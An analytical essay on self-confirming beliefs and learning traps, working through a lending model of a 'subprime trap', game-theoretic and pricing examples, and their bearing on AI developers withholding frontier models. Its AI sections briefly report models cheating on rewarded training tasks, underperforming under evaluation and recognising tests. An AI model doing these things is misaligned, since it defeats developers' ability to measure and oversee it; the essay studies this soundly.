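# Can an AI developer learn the true risk of models it withholds?

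## What is a self-confirming belief, and where could one arise in AI testing?

A self-confirming belief is one that leads its holder to act in ways that never produce evidence against it. People and organisations see the results of the options they choose, but they rarely see what the other options would have led to. Fear of an option can therefore keep them from choosing it, which also keeps them from getting evidence that could correct the fear. The fear may be accurate, but they would go on believing it even if it were wrong.

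A bank, for example, has to approve a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. If the bank thinks a whole group is too risky and rejects everyone in it, it will never see the repayments that could change its mind. People in finance use the term "reject inference problem" for the difficulty of working out how rejected applicants would have behaved (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2026, *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*). Game theorists study the general case as self-confirming equilibrium, an idea of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, in which every player correctly predicts what actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen after moves nobody makes.

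A company that trains a powerful AI model faces a similar choice when it decides whether to let the public use it. For years the industry usually added safeguards and released its models, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, and the question stayed mostly theoretical until 2026. That year Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. By November people inside both companies were debating whether to keep all future frontier models (the most capable ones) for internal use only, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

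### How evidence changes a belief, or fails to

A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities before seeing a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. Statisticians call the step from prior to posterior updating. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

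Suppose a bank thinks a group of borrowers is either sound, with a 5% chance of default on each loan, or risky, with a 20% chance. It starts with a 70% probability that the group is risky, and it lends only when that probability is below 50%. One repaid loan would lower the probability to about 66% (0.70 × 0.80 / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95)). Five repayments in a row would lower it to just under 50%, enough for the bank to lend, and ten would lower it to about 30%. But under its rule the bank never makes the first loan, so it gets no repayment evidence and the probability stays at 70%.

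If the group is in fact sound, the bank is in a learning trap, a situation in which a self-confirming belief is wrong and stays uncorrected. If the group really is risky, the bank happens to be right, but it has still stopped learning. Whether a learner has stopped receiving evidence is therefore a separate question from whether its belief is mistaken. The bank can answer only the first from its own lending records.

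Excessive optimism, unlike excessive pessimism, corrects itself. A risky group would produce five straight repayments about a third of the time, so a bank that made five trial loans might well decide to keep lending when it shouldn't. It would then lose money on defaults and learn that it was wrong. The pessimistic bank avoids these losses by not lending, but it also never sees the repayments that would correct its belief.

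Bouyamourn and Tolbert use the term "subprime trap" for the learning trap in their lending model, where a mainstream bank never lends to a creditworthy group. The bank holds back because of a Value-at-Risk constraint, a rule that the chance of a loss beyond a set size must stay below a set level. For example, a bank might insist on at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a given period. The way out is exploration, which means taking an action partly for what it will teach. In the earlier example, the bank would explore by making five loans that it expects to be bad.

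### The stages at which a developer can learn

An AI developer's release threshold is like the bank's lending rule. It is the level of estimated risk above which the developer will not release a model. A model class is like the group of borrowers. It is a group of models that the developer treats alike because they share a level or kind of capability. A developer has an advantage over the bank because it can study a model at several points before release.

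A developer's earliest evidence about a model comes from training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers expose a model to a very large amount of data over weeks or months, then alternate between refining and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. So the developer has measurements long before it has a product. Training can show how quickly the model's skills are growing and reveal some bad habits, such as a tendency to cheat on the tasks that earn it rewards. It shows very little about users because there are none yet.

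A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model before its release, including tests during training. Benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Testers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards to find out how much the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial on virology protocols, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The comparison groups had either help from another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or no help.

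Tests like these are better at showing that a model has a skill than at showing that it lacks one. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models performed below their ability under evaluation, and they report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change a model's behaviour. It mostly weakens the evidence from reassuring results. If a dangerous model is as likely to pass a test as a safe one, a pass should hardly change the developer's belief, just as a bank would learn nothing from a repaid loan if risky and sound borrowers repaid equally often.

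Internal use, meaning use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, normally comes before release. Delaney and colleagues put the internal period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at six weeks or more for Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal systems can also have powers customers never get, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. Weeks of real work under those conditions may well bring out behaviour that a short test would miss. But employees are a small and unusual group of users, presumably with few criminals among them, and the version they use may lack safeguards a public version would have. Internal use therefore probably reveals more about how a model behaves when left to work than about what a malicious stranger could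 do with it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged work they do, such as AI research or the evaluation of other models. By that definition, a model can be on sale to the public and internally deployed at the same time.

Restricted access is release to vetted users only. It is one of several options between full release and none, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives gradual release, gated access and hosted access as examples. It lets the developer watch outsiders apply the model to real problems, with tools and purposes that its own testers may not have thought of. The vetting that makes this safer also screens out the people the developer is most worried about, so a clean record among approved users is weaker evidence of how everyone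 else would use the model.

General release is the only stage at which nearly anyone can try the model, so it exposes the safeguards to many attackers. The developer could also estimate harm directly from the incidents that follow, or from their absence. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can monitor use and withdraw access, but it largely loses both abilities if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

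Even general release leaves gaps in the evidence about a model's risk. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed and difficult to trace. The gap is widest for tail risk, the risk from events that are very rare and very harmful. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a released model has a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the 1-in-100 figure being correct from 50% to about 48%.

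### Capability and realised risk

Capability is what a model could do, while realised risk is the harm its use in the world causes. The stages before release produce mostly evidence of capability. In bank lending, that evidence would be the application file, and evidence of realised risk would be the repayment record.

For a model's capability to cause harm, somebody must try to use the model harmfully or the model must attempt something harmful on its own, and the attempt must then get past the safeguards and work outside the laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task does little by itself to establish when the system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows the feared consequences.

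Some invented figures show how far the two can diverge. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for a certain kind of cyberattack, safeguards would stop 99% of them, and the model would succeed in 90% of the remaining attempts. If half of the successful attackers would have managed with older tools anyway, the model adds between four and five attacks a year (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the safeguards stop only 90% of people, it adds 45, even though its capability is the same. An evaluation can measure the model's success rate fairly well, and red-teaming gives some idea of how well the safeguards hold. The number of people who would try is much harder to know without releasing the model.

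Test results can understate or overstate a model's danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so the tests missed a harm that use would have exposed. Bengio and colleagues also find that test performance often overstates practical usefulness, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. If this is also true for attackers, a developer that judges danger directly from test scores will overestimate it.

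The risk of a withheld model is the harm that would follow if the developer released it, which depends on how and when it is released and with what safeguards. The model therefore has no single "true risk". An estimate for hosted access this year may not hold for published weights, or for next year, when defenders may have repaired the flaws that the model can find.

### Stopping release and stopping testing

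When a bank with no other source of data rejects a group, it also stops learning about that group. A developer can withhold a model and keep learning about it. Withholding means not making a trained model available to the general public, so the developer can still test it, use it, and give vetted outsiders access to it. In its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a limited set of partners would use the model for defensive cybersecurity, and that it would use its findings to guide the release of later models and their safeguards. So we can't tell how much a company is still learning about a kind of model just from the fact that it has stopped releasing that kind.

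Withholding a model doesn't eliminate its risk either. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, warns that thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November 2026, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Because things can go wrong in-house, a developer will get some evidence of realised risk even from models it never releases.

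A self-confirming belief could still arise, but under narrower conditions than in lending. The developer would have to place a model class above its risk threshold for release, withhold every model in the class, and collect no other evidence that could lower its estimate. That could happen if the estimate rests mainly on how the public would use the model, which in-house tests barely measure. It could also happen if the developer heavily discounts clean test results as possible evaluation awareness but counts bad results in full. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a developer from one whose caution is well founded, since, as Bengio and colleagues found, there is no established mechanism for validating developers' pre-release decisions about how much risk to accept.

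## How does the subprime trap work?

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model has two banks and two groups of borrowers. The mainstream bank, Bank L, charges low interest, and the subprime bank, Bank H, charges more. Group W is the racial majority and group B is the racial minority. Bank L would lend to both groups if it knew the facts, but it starts out overestimating how much its returns from group B would vary.

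### The borrowers, the banks and the loss limit

In each period of the model, Bank H chooses a premium, ν, to add to the baseline interest rate that Bank L charges. Both groups apply to both banks, and each bank approves or rejects each group. Borrowers with two offers take the cheaper one, and those with one offer take it unless the premium is so high that they would rather not borrow. Each bank then sees the returns on its own loans, but nothing about the borrowers it rejected or those who went to the other bank.

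The return from lending to a group for one period is a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the average return. Its variance, σ², measures how widely returns spread around that average, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that both groups have the same positive mean and that both banks know it. Bank L therefore knows that lending to group B would make money on average, and is unsure only about the variance, which determines how bad a bad period could get. This differs from the earlier five-loan example, where the bank was unsure how often borrowers would default.

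Bank L wants profit, but its Value-at-Risk constraint comes first:

P(profit < ρ) ≤ α

Here ρ is the loss limit, written as a negative number, and α is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Bouyamourn and Tolbert give 1% and 5% as typical tolerances. The bank rejects every option that breaks the rule and picks the most profitable of the rest, so expected profit can't make up for a breach. The rule also applies to each period separately, so the bank can't slightly exceed the limit this year to learn something that would raise profits over the next ten.

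In an invented example, each group has a mean return of 1, the loss limit is −1 and the tolerance is 5%. The variance is 1 for group W and 1.2 for group B, but Bank L believes group B's variance is 3. When the bank lends to both groups, the groups' means add together, and so do their variances.

| Bank L lends to | Mean profit | Variance of profit | Chance of losing more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
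| Group W only | 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Both groups, as the bank believes | 2 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Both groups, in fact | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2% |

The bank rejects group B because 6.7% exceeds its tolerance of 5%. But lending to both groups would double its expected profit compared with lending to group W alone, and would make a breach slightly less likely because gains from one group can offset losses from the other.

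Variances add in this way only if the two groups' returns are independent. If a recession would hurt both groups at once, the combined variance is higher. If the correlation between the groups' returns were above about 0.51, the true chance of a breach in this example would exceed 5%, and the bank would be right to refuse. In a February 2025 version of the paper, Bouyamourn and Tolbert added standard deviations instead of variances, which is correct only if the two groups' returns are perfectly correlated. Its thresholds therefore differ from those in the 2026 version, which this section follows.

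### The highest variance each bank will accept

Bouyamourn and Tolbert turn the loss limit into a ceiling on the bank's estimate of group B's variance, which they write as σ̂²_B. Bank L lends to both groups only if

σ̂²_B ≤ ((ρ − 2μ) / Φ⁻¹(α))² − σ²_W

The term Φ⁻¹(α) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share α of a normal distribution lies. For a 5% tolerance, it is −1.645. In the example, the ceiling is (3 / 1.645)² − 1, or about 2.33. Bank L's estimate of 3 exceeds this ceiling, although the true value of 1.2 is well below it.

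A bank that lends to only one group has a separate variance ceiling, ((ρ − μ) / Φ⁻¹(α))², which is about 1.48 in the example. Bouyamourn and Tolbert use this ceiling to define a creditworthy group. Both groups' true variances are below it, so both are creditworthy by that definition.

The formulas for Bank H are the same, except that the mean return is multiplied by 1 + ν, so a higher premium gives a higher ceiling. With a premium of 0.85, Bank H's single-group ceiling in the example would be about 3. Bank H could then lend to group B with the same estimate that stops Bank L from doing so.

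However, the formula for Bank H in this step mistakenly treats the premium as if it also made losses smaller. Under the model's payoff rule, the premium only increases Bank H's gains. So if Bank H lends only to group B, it loses more than 1 in exactly the same cases as Bank L would, whatever premium it charges. Its true ceiling is 1.48, and with an estimate of 3 it would see a 12% chance of a breach and refuse too.

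The story can still work if Bank H accepts bigger losses. A loss limit of about −1.85 would be enough in the example, and the February 2025 version by Bouyamourn and Tolbert did allow each bank its own limit. The mistake affects whether group B can get expensive loans or none, but not whether Bank L learns.

### How the bank forms and changes its estimate

Bank L's prior for group B's variance is an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for a quantity that must be positive. It has two parameters, a shape a and a scale b, and its mean is b / (a − 1). The bank uses this mean as its estimate. The distribution is convenient because an inverse-gamma prior combined with normally distributed returns produces an inverse-gamma posterior, so updating requires only simple arithmetic. After M loans to the group, the estimate is

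(b + ½ × the sum of squared deviations) / (a + ½M − 1)

where each deviation is the difference between one loan's return and the known mean. Returns close to the mean pull the estimate down, and returns far from it push the estimate up. The shape measures how firmly the bank holds its opinion. A prior with shape 3 and scale 6 and a prior with shape 21 and scale 60 both give an estimate of 3, but the same few loans will move the first much more than the second. Bank L decides on the estimate alone, so a firm opinion and a mere guess lead it to the same refusal.

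Bouyamourn and Tolbert attribute the high starting estimate to missing information. The bank adjusts an initial guess using historical files, and group B has fewer complete files. Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that the files show a variance of 1 for both groups and conclude that the bank must estimate a higher variance for group B.

A group with fewer files looks riskier only if the bank's initial guess is higher than the variance in the files. The bank's estimate is a weighted average of the two, and fewer files mean more weight on the guess. If the variance in the files is 1 and the initial guess is 3, from a prior with shape 3 and scale 6, four files would bring the estimate down to 2 and a hundred would bring it down to about 1.08. The group with fewer files would then look riskier. If the guess were 0.5, with the same shape, four files would give 0.75 and a hundred would give 0.98, so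 the group with fewer files would look safer. The trap therefore requires the bank to start out pessimistic about groups it knows little about. Cautious lenders may well think this way, but that is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from a shortage of data.

From then on, Bank L changes its estimate only when it sees returns on its own loans to group B. Bouyamourn and Tolbert call this a key assumption, and the trap depends on it.

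### Why Bank L never lends to group B

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's main theorem is that the model has an equilibrium in which Bank L lends only to group W in every period, while Bank H very probably lends to group B at the highest premium borrowers will accept. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proof of the part about Bank L uses induction. It shows that the claim is true in the first period and that, if it is true in any period, it is also true in the next.

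1. In period 1, Bank L's estimate of group B's variance is above its ceiling (3 against 2.33 in the example), so it rejects the group.
2. Suppose the bank rejects group B in some period. It then sees no returns from the group, and its estimate stays the same. The ceiling has not moved either, so the bank rejects the group again in the next period.

The bank therefore rejects group B forever without making any logical error. Waiting doesn't help, because every period is the same as the first.

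The proof that Bank L stops learning does not depend on group B's true variance. The induction requires only a starting estimate above the ceiling and a bank that learns from nothing but its own loans, so it would hold even if the true variance were 3 and the bank were right to refuse. Bouyamourn and Tolbert separately assume that group B's variance is low enough for Bank L to lend, which makes the refusal a mistake. They do not derive this assumption from the model or take it from data.

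The paper uses "equal creditworthiness" to mean only that the two groups have the same average return. Group B's returns can have higher variance, as they do in the example, so a bank with full information could still regard group B as somewhat riskier.

The theorem's result is less certain for Bank H because a run of unusual early returns could push the bank's estimate above its own ceiling. Bouyamourn and Tolbert argue that the chance of this goes to zero as Bank H makes more loans. The chance does shrink, but the early risk never goes away. If Bank H's estimate crossed the ceiling after a few loans, the bank would stop lending and learning, as Bank L did, and would never make the later loans that would have corrected the estimate. A bank can therefore fall into a learning trap through bad luck as well as through a pessimistic prior.

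Bouyamourn and Tolbert extend the model to many banks with different interest rates and find that only banks charging more than a certain premium lend to group B. Competition among these banks brings the premium down to the lowest at which any of them can lend. Group B pays less than it would to a single subprime bank, but the cheapest banks still learn nothing about the group.

### How a subsidy ends the trap

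A regulator can get Bank L to lend by covering part of its risk. Bouyamourn and Tolbert calculate the smallest payment per period that would bring the bank back within its loss limit:

s = ρ − 2μ − Φ⁻¹(α) × √(σ²_W + σ̂²_B)

If the result is negative, the bank needs no subsidy. In the example, the subsidy is −3 + 1.645 × 2, or about 0.29. With that payment, Bank L thinks the chance of a breach is exactly 5%, and it lends to group B. It then sees the return and updates its estimate, which changes the subsidy it needs in the next period.

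How long this takes depends on how firmly the bank holds its opinion. Suppose the variance of the returns it observes always equals the true variance of 1.2. Under the weak prior (shape 3, scale 6), the estimate falls from 3 to 2.64, then 2.40, then 2.23, which is below the ceiling of 2.33. The bank needs three subsidised loans, at a total cost of about 0.46. Under the strong prior (shape 21, scale 60), it needs 24, at a total cost of about 3.1.

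Real returns would be less regular. Under the weak prior, the estimate would be below the ceiling about 56% of the time after two loans and 69% after three. If a surprising return later pushed the estimate back above the ceiling, the subsidy would have to restart, which Bouyamourn and Tolbert's scheme allows for.

Their second theorem is that if group B's true variance is below the ceiling, then with probability one Bank L will eventually keep lending without the subsidy. As the loans add up, Bank L's estimate approaches the true variance by the law of large numbers, so it eventually falls below the ceiling and stays there. Bank H must then cut its premium to zero to keep any borrowers, so group B pays the mainstream rate.

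The time is finite, but the theorem sets no upper bound on it. The theorem also requires the regulator to be right about the borrowers. If group B's true variance were 3, the estimate would settle near 3, and the regulator would keep paying about 0.29 per period indefinitely. A real programme would need a rule for when to stop paying, which the model doesn't include.

The condition in the theorem also needs a correction. Bouyamourn and Tolbert state it with the ceiling for lending to one group alone, but their proof relies on the ceiling for lending to both, which can be lower when mean returns are small. For example, if group W has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, the single-group ceiling is about 0.45 and the ceiling for both is about 0.13. A group B with a variance of 0.42 would then count as creditworthy, yet the bank would never lend to both groups without a subsidy. This section's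 example satisfies the condition with either ceiling.

The help can be a temporary guarantee instead of a cash payment. Bouyamourn and Tolbert show that any such guarantee works if it keeps the bank within its loss limit while it gathers data. The guarantee can be very cheap. In the first period of the example, the regulator could promise to cover only losses beyond 1, up to a maximum of 0.29. The true probability of such losses is just 2.2%, so the promise would cost less than 0.007 on average. Bouyamourn and Tolbert compare the idea to existing US programmes, such as the Federal Housing Administration's mortgage insurance, and suggest that these would do more good if they covered extreme losses for a limited learning period.

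A bank needs a larger subsidy if it limits risk using Expected Shortfall, the average result across the worst outcomes, because this stricter rule sets a lower ceiling on variance.

### Two cheaper ways out

In the model, Bank L must either make group B a full loan or reject it. If it could make a smaller loan, it could lend to group B immediately, without a subsidy and without changing its belief about the variance.

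If the bank makes a loan a sixth of the normal size, the expected return falls to a sixth, but the variance falls to a thirty-sixth, because variance is proportional to the square of the amount. Even if the bank still believes the full loan has a variance of 3, it would calculate that adding this small loan reduces the chance of a breach from 2.3% to 1.9%. It could lend up to about 79% of the full amount and stay within its limit. The bank would learn as much about the variance from a small loan as from a full one, since it could scale the return back up.

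The same reasoning works for any estimate, however pessimistic, as long as the two groups' returns are independent and the loan is small enough. A bank can't offer a family a sixth of a mortgage, and small loans have fixed costs that the model leaves out, but the bank could approve one applicant in six. If those borrowers' returns were independent, the bank would put the chance of a breach at about 3.8%, still under 5%. Bouyamourn and Tolbert acknowledge that banks could learn through deliberate experiments when the loss limit allows them. In their model, the limit prevents experiments largely because every experiment must be full-sized.

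Although Bank L never sees the returns on Bank H's loans, it could also learn from seeing that Bank H keeps making them. Suppose Bank H has a ceiling of 3 and has lent to group B for so long that its estimate must be accurate. Bank L could then rule out every variance above 3. Under the weak prior, that would lower its estimate from 3 to about 1.8, and it would start lending. Under the strong prior, its estimate would fall only to about 2.5, and it would still refuse.

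Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that a bank learns only from its own loans. In practice, US banks have some information about their rivals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, says in *2024 HMDA data on mortgage lending now available* that anyone can download each reporting lender's loan-level mortgage records. The records cover applications and lending decisions but not repayments, so a bank could see that a rival kept lending to a group but not whether the loans were repaid.

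### What the mortgage data can and can't support

Bouyamourn and Tolbert motivate their model with records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They analysed 431,551 applications from 2024 for conventional home purchase loans, which no federal agency insures or guarantees. All came from single applicants listed as Black or White, of whom 19,263 (4.5%) were Black. Income was missing for 2.3% of Black applicants and 1.2% of White applicants, and the ratio of debt payments to income was missing for 4.0% and 1.3%, respectively.

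| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate, complete data | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Denial rate, income missing | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| Interest spread if approved, complete data | 0.85 points | 0.62 points |
| Interest spread if approved, income missing | 1.12 points | 0.74 points |

The interest spread is the difference between a borrower's rate and the best rates available to prime borrowers, and its figures come from 247,329 of the applications. Denial rates were higher when income was missing, by 31.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 13.3 points for White applicants. Bouyamourn and Tolbert treat the gap between the two groups as the puzzle their model might explain. They call their analysis descriptive, and it doesn't test the mechanism.

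The pattern also supports the model less than it first appears to. Denial rates rose by similar factors when income was missing, 2.2 for Black applicants and 2.4 for White applicants. So few applications lacked an income figure that they can explain very little of the overall gap in denial rates. The gap was 16.3 points among applicants with complete data, and including those with missing income raises it to about 17.

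A missing income figure is also different from a short credit history, which is what makes files thin in the model. The figure may even be missing because of the lender's decision. Two economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, note that lenders have to report some risk factors, including the debt-to-income ratio, only if they relied on them (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*). A lender that turned someone down for another reason might therefore leave the ratio out.

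The sample has unusually high denial rates. For 2023, the CFPB's *FFIEC publishes 2023 data on mortgage lending* gives rates of 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic White applicants on conventional loans to buy a home to live in, far below those in the table. The restriction to single applicants may account for some of the difference. According to the CFPB's *§ 1003.5 Disclosure and reporting*, lenders must report every quarter if they handled at least 60,000 applications and loans in the previous year. Bouyamourn and Tolbert describe this as the threshold for having to report at all. Many smaller lenders also report, and the 2024 records come from 4,908 institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FFIEC publishes 2024 data on mortgage lending* (2025).

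The denial rates in the table also don't account for differences in credit scores, debts or down payments. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that include these factors. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After the researchers adjusted for risk factors and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the gap fell to about 2 percentage points. They found signs that risk factors they could not observe directly explained part of the remaining gap.

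Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied the same two years and were less willing to attribute the remaining gap to unobserved risk. The gaps in their data also shrank after adjustment but stayed large enough to matter. They calculated that if a missing factor were as closely linked to race and lending decisions as credit scores are, it could explain some of the difference in prices, but not the difference in approvals. So there may be an unexplained gap that a model like the subprime trap could account for, but it is much smaller than the gap in raw denial rates.

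It is also unclear how often a limit on a bank's own losses would decide the matter. Bhutta and colleagues report that only about 20% of mortgages stay on the books of banks and other lenders. Government-related programmes buy, insure or guarantee most of the rest, so the original lender doesn't carry most of the credit risk on those loans. These arrangements also make defaults a poor guide to whether a loan was profitable.

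None of these studies measures the model's two main quantities, a lender's estimate of the variance and the loss limit it applies. A proper test would need both, along with the returns on loans the lender made to a group it had previously rejected. A temporary guarantee might lead a lender to make such loans. If the lender's estimate then fell and it kept lending after the guarantee ended, the subprime trap would be a good explanation of its earlier refusals. If the estimate stayed high after many loans, the lender would have been right about the group.

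## When does a learner stop experimenting for good?

Bank L in the lending model never looks beyond the current period. A patient learner escapes some traps that catch a short-sighted one, but economists have known since the 1970s that a learner can plan ahead, reason without error and still give up the better option for good.

### Beliefs that fit everything the players see

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that arise in play. Nash equilibrium, the standard idea of a stable outcome in game theory, is stricter because it requires each strategy to be a best response to what the others would really do, even in situations that never arise.

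Suppose a shop pays its supplier £100 a crate and believes the supplier would stop selling to it if asked for a discount. In fact the supplier would accept £90. The shop never asks, so year after year each correctly predicts what the other will do. Asking once would reveal the mistake, but the shop has no reason to ask while it holds that belief.

The definition describes a resting point. Whether a learner would stay there depends on how much it values what a trial could teach it.

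### How much patience a trial takes

Suppose a safe option yields 0.5 every period. The learner thinks there is a 40% chance that a new option always yields 1 and a 60% chance that it always yields 0. One trial would reveal which is true.

The trial pays 0.4 on average, 0.1 less than the safe option, so a learner that ignores the future never makes it. A learner that looks ahead also counts the 40% chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every later period. Let δ be the weight it gives each period relative to the one before. If the choice repeats forever, the learner tries the new option when

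0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5δ > 0.5

The left side is the learner's average payoff per period if it makes the trial, with later periods weighted less. The condition holds when δ is above one third. If the learner could use the discovery in only one later period, δ would have to be above one half.

A learner that is more pessimistic about a new option needs more patience to try it. The learner tries the option when p > (1 − δ) / (2 − δ), where p is the probability that the option is good and δ measures the learner's patience.

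| Weight on the next period (δ) | Probability of success needed for a trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 50% |
| 1/3 | above 40% |
| 0.9 | above 9.1% |
| 0.99 | above 1.0% |

As long as the learner discounts the future at all, some beliefs will keep it from ever experimenting. With a δ of 0.9 and a 5% chance of success, it sticks to the safe option, which is the best policy given what it knows. If its probabilities are well calibrated, this choice will be right 19 times out of 20. In the remaining case, the learner will permanently earn half of what it could have.

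A hard risk limit, like the one Bank L faces, changes the result. Suppose the learner must also keep the chance of earning less than 0.25 in any period to 5% or below. The trial has a 60% chance of yielding nothing, so the limit rules it out at every value of δ. Even at a δ of 0.99, the learner must forgo the trial, although it would raise the expected discounted total from 50 to 69.7. The learner could run the trial only if it were already at least 95% sure that the new option was good. Without the limit, even a learner with no interest in the future would try the option at just over 50%, so the limit restricts experimentation more than short-sightedness does.

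The learner could make the trial if the limit applied to its average payoff over ten periods, because one failure followed by nine safe periods averages 0.45. It could also put only half its stake into the new option, as Bank L could make smaller loans. It would then earn at least 0.25 even if the trial failed.

Some learning algorithms avoid the trap by choosing partly at random. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. Here it would try the new option 40% of the time, which gives a 99% chance of trying it within ten periods. A hard limit would block these random trials too.

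### A patient seller can settle on the wrong price

In real markets, a seller can rarely learn the demand for its product from one trial. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether a seller who sets prices to earn the most in the long run is sure to learn it eventually. The answer is generally no, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts.

Rothschild's seller chooses from a fixed list of prices, and chance affects whether each customer buys. Suppose the higher of two prices is better, but the first few customers happen to refuse it. The seller's estimate for that price falls, and eventually another attempt costs more than the information is worth. The seller then moves to the lower price and from then on learns only about that one. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, call it well known that this can always happen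 when a learner discounts the future and the results of one option carry no information about the others.

The range of cases in which a seller will give up income to learn about demand can be narrow. In the two-period model in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), each buyer values the product at either 1 or some lower amount, and the seller doesn't know how common the high valuation is. The seller learns from buyers' responses if it charges 1, but learns nothing if it charges the lower amount, because everyone buys. If the seller thinks every frequency of high valuations is equally likely, the paper's formula implies that it will give up expected income to learn only when the lower amount is between 0.50 and about 0.56. Above that range, it never tests the higher price, even if every buyer would pay it.

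In Loginova and Taylor's main result, a single returning buyer who knows that the seller is learning may refuse a price it would otherwise accept, to keep the next price low. The seller then often does best to set prices that reveal nothing about the buyer. So a learner can also stop experimenting because the party it studies has a reason to distort the results.

A seller can stop learning even while it keeps making sales. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which one of two demand lines is correct. On the first, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and on the second it is 0.8 − 0.3p. Both lines give a 50% chance at a price of 1. A seller that thinks the second line has a two-thirds probability of being correct, and cares only about the next sale, will charge exactly 1. It then sells to about half its customers whichever line is correct, so its belief never changes. It loses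 about 8% of its possible revenue if the first line is correct and about 6% if the second is.

In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that even a seller who follows the best long-run policy can end up at such a price. Harrison and colleagues found that a seller can prevent this by avoiding prices at which the two lines predict nearly the same sales. The seller's belief then approaches the truth exponentially fast. Two modified pricing rules of this kind keep the expected total loss below a fixed amount, however many customers arrive. A steady flow of data is therefore weak evidence that somebody is still learning, because learning also requires data that would be likely to look different if the belief were wrong.

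### Bad early luck

Bad early results can trap even a learner with no prejudice, as they could trap Bank H. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that, as Fujikawa describes it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, has burned itself on a hot stove and won't jump on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they like and avoid the ones where they had a bad meal, so they rarely find out when the bad meal was a fluke.

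An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each trial of a new option has a 60% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0, while the safe option always gives 0.5. A learner tries the new option until its failures outnumber its successes, then goes back to the safe one for good. Although the new option is better on average, two thirds of such learners will eventually abandon it, and 40% of all learners will do so after a single trial. Everyone who abandons it will have seen results that justify the decision.

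 The 40% is a share of all the learners, since each has a 40% chance of failing at the first attempt.

If the new option is instead the worse one, with a 40% chance of yielding 1, every learner eventually gives it up, after an average of five trials and a loss of about 0.5 in payoff. So this rule always corrects undue optimism, quickly and with little loss, but leaves most undue pessimism in place.

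Learners that are slower to quit do better with good options. If they quit only when failures outnumber successes by five, just 13% abandon the better option. However, they take 25 trials on average to drop a bad option, losing about 2.5. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias against risky and new options. They offered this bias as an alternative to the usual explanation for cautious organisations, which is that they dislike risk. An organisation with no such dislike may still avoid these options because it repeats what has worked.

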